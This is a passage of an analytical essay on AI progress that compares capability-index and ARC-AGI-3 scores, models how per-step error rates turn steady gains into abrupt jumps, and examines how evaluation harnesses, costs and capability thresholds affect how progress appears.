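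The scores in the table are official ARC Prize scores. The index scores come from Epoch AI, except Astra's, which comes from Lee. Epoch AI's figures for the same model can differ by about a point between editions.

| Model | Released | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 162 | 30.2% |
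| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out two weeks apart and have almost the same score on the index, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change". The record is too short to show how many years of progress the rise represents, because there is no earlier trend for comparison.

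### Many steps, one score

Steady progress can produce an abrupt rise in scores on one test if each task takes many steps. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making an error at each step, and a single error ruins the task. In the table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Steps completed half of the time | Success on 10-step tasks | Success on 100-step tasks |
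|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 17 | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 34 | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 95% | 61% |

Someone who tested only 100-step tasks would see almost no progress at first and then a steep rise, while someone who tested 10-step tasks would see most of the progress early. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the length of task a model can complete has no upper limit, while a test score stops at 100 percent, so the same progress gives two very different curves. An index that combines many tests rises more smoothly because it averages over their separate steep phases. Integer-programming solvers similarly improved smoothly overall but suddenly on individual problems.

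But this effect is too weak to explain ARC-AGI-3 by itself. Going from 0.5 to 62.7 percent requires the error rate per step to fall about 11-fold. If errors fell only as fast as the loss does, that would take at least 7 million times more training compute. The 11 points between Opus 4.6 and Astra on the index correspond to only about 5 times more effective compute, which would have raised the score to less than 2 percent. The formula is crude, and ARC Prize's scoring is more complicated than counting finished tasks, but the gap is so large that something must have helped with these games in particular.

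One candidate is the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000. With the other, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. On the games Astra solved with both, the second harness used 49 percent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness.

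Older models gained too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from changes to the harness alone. Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2 percent, but this is the vendor's own result. As with the slack in neglected programs, the models already had much of the ability, and a change in ordinary software made it usable almost at once. These cases also suggest that the models themselves improved less suddenly than their official scores did, since earlier models might have done much better with a different harness.

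### What the scores leave out

Neither the index nor ARC-AGI-3 isolates the effect of efficiency gains. Between 2024 and 2026, developers spent more on training, found better methods, let their models reason for longer and improved the software around them. Epoch AI uses statistics on frontier models to estimate how much extra training compute and better software each contributed, but we can't tell from the trend what one large speedup would have done on a constant budget. ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect the same mix of causes, and developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games.

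Price comparisons are more direct evidence of efficiency. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index at about 40 percent of the cost per task and with about a third of the output tokens. In November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scores 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, a moderate gain, at less than a third of the cost.

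### A smooth average and practical thresholds

People who expect steady progress can say that large speedups usually end up this way. Reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and costs fell severalfold within months, yet the best index score still rose a few points at a time. High scores also don't translate directly into finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

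People who expect sudden jumps can answer that an average matters less than specific abilities, such as whether an AI system can do a particular job for a company or, for a government, whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the harm from some dangerous capabilities may come once a model passes a fixed threshold. A few index points can then matter a great deal. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are only 4 index points apart, but *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports success rates of 6.3 and 16.1 percent for them on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos.

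The two readings conflict only if many important thresholds lie close together. So far, models seem to cross them at different times. Lee puts Astra at 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Epoch AI described a complex board game at which AI systems still struggle to learn from experience in the same month as the report on software vulnerabilities. A speedup that helped every task equally would push models over the threshold on some tasks, but on others they would still be far below it or already past it.

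A large speedup could still suddenly change who has a capability. Suppose only the richest developer can afford to train a model that passes some threshold. If training became ten times cheaper, every developer with at least a tenth of the richest developer's budget could train one too. The number of developers able to do so might rise sharply within months, even if the best model improved no faster than before.
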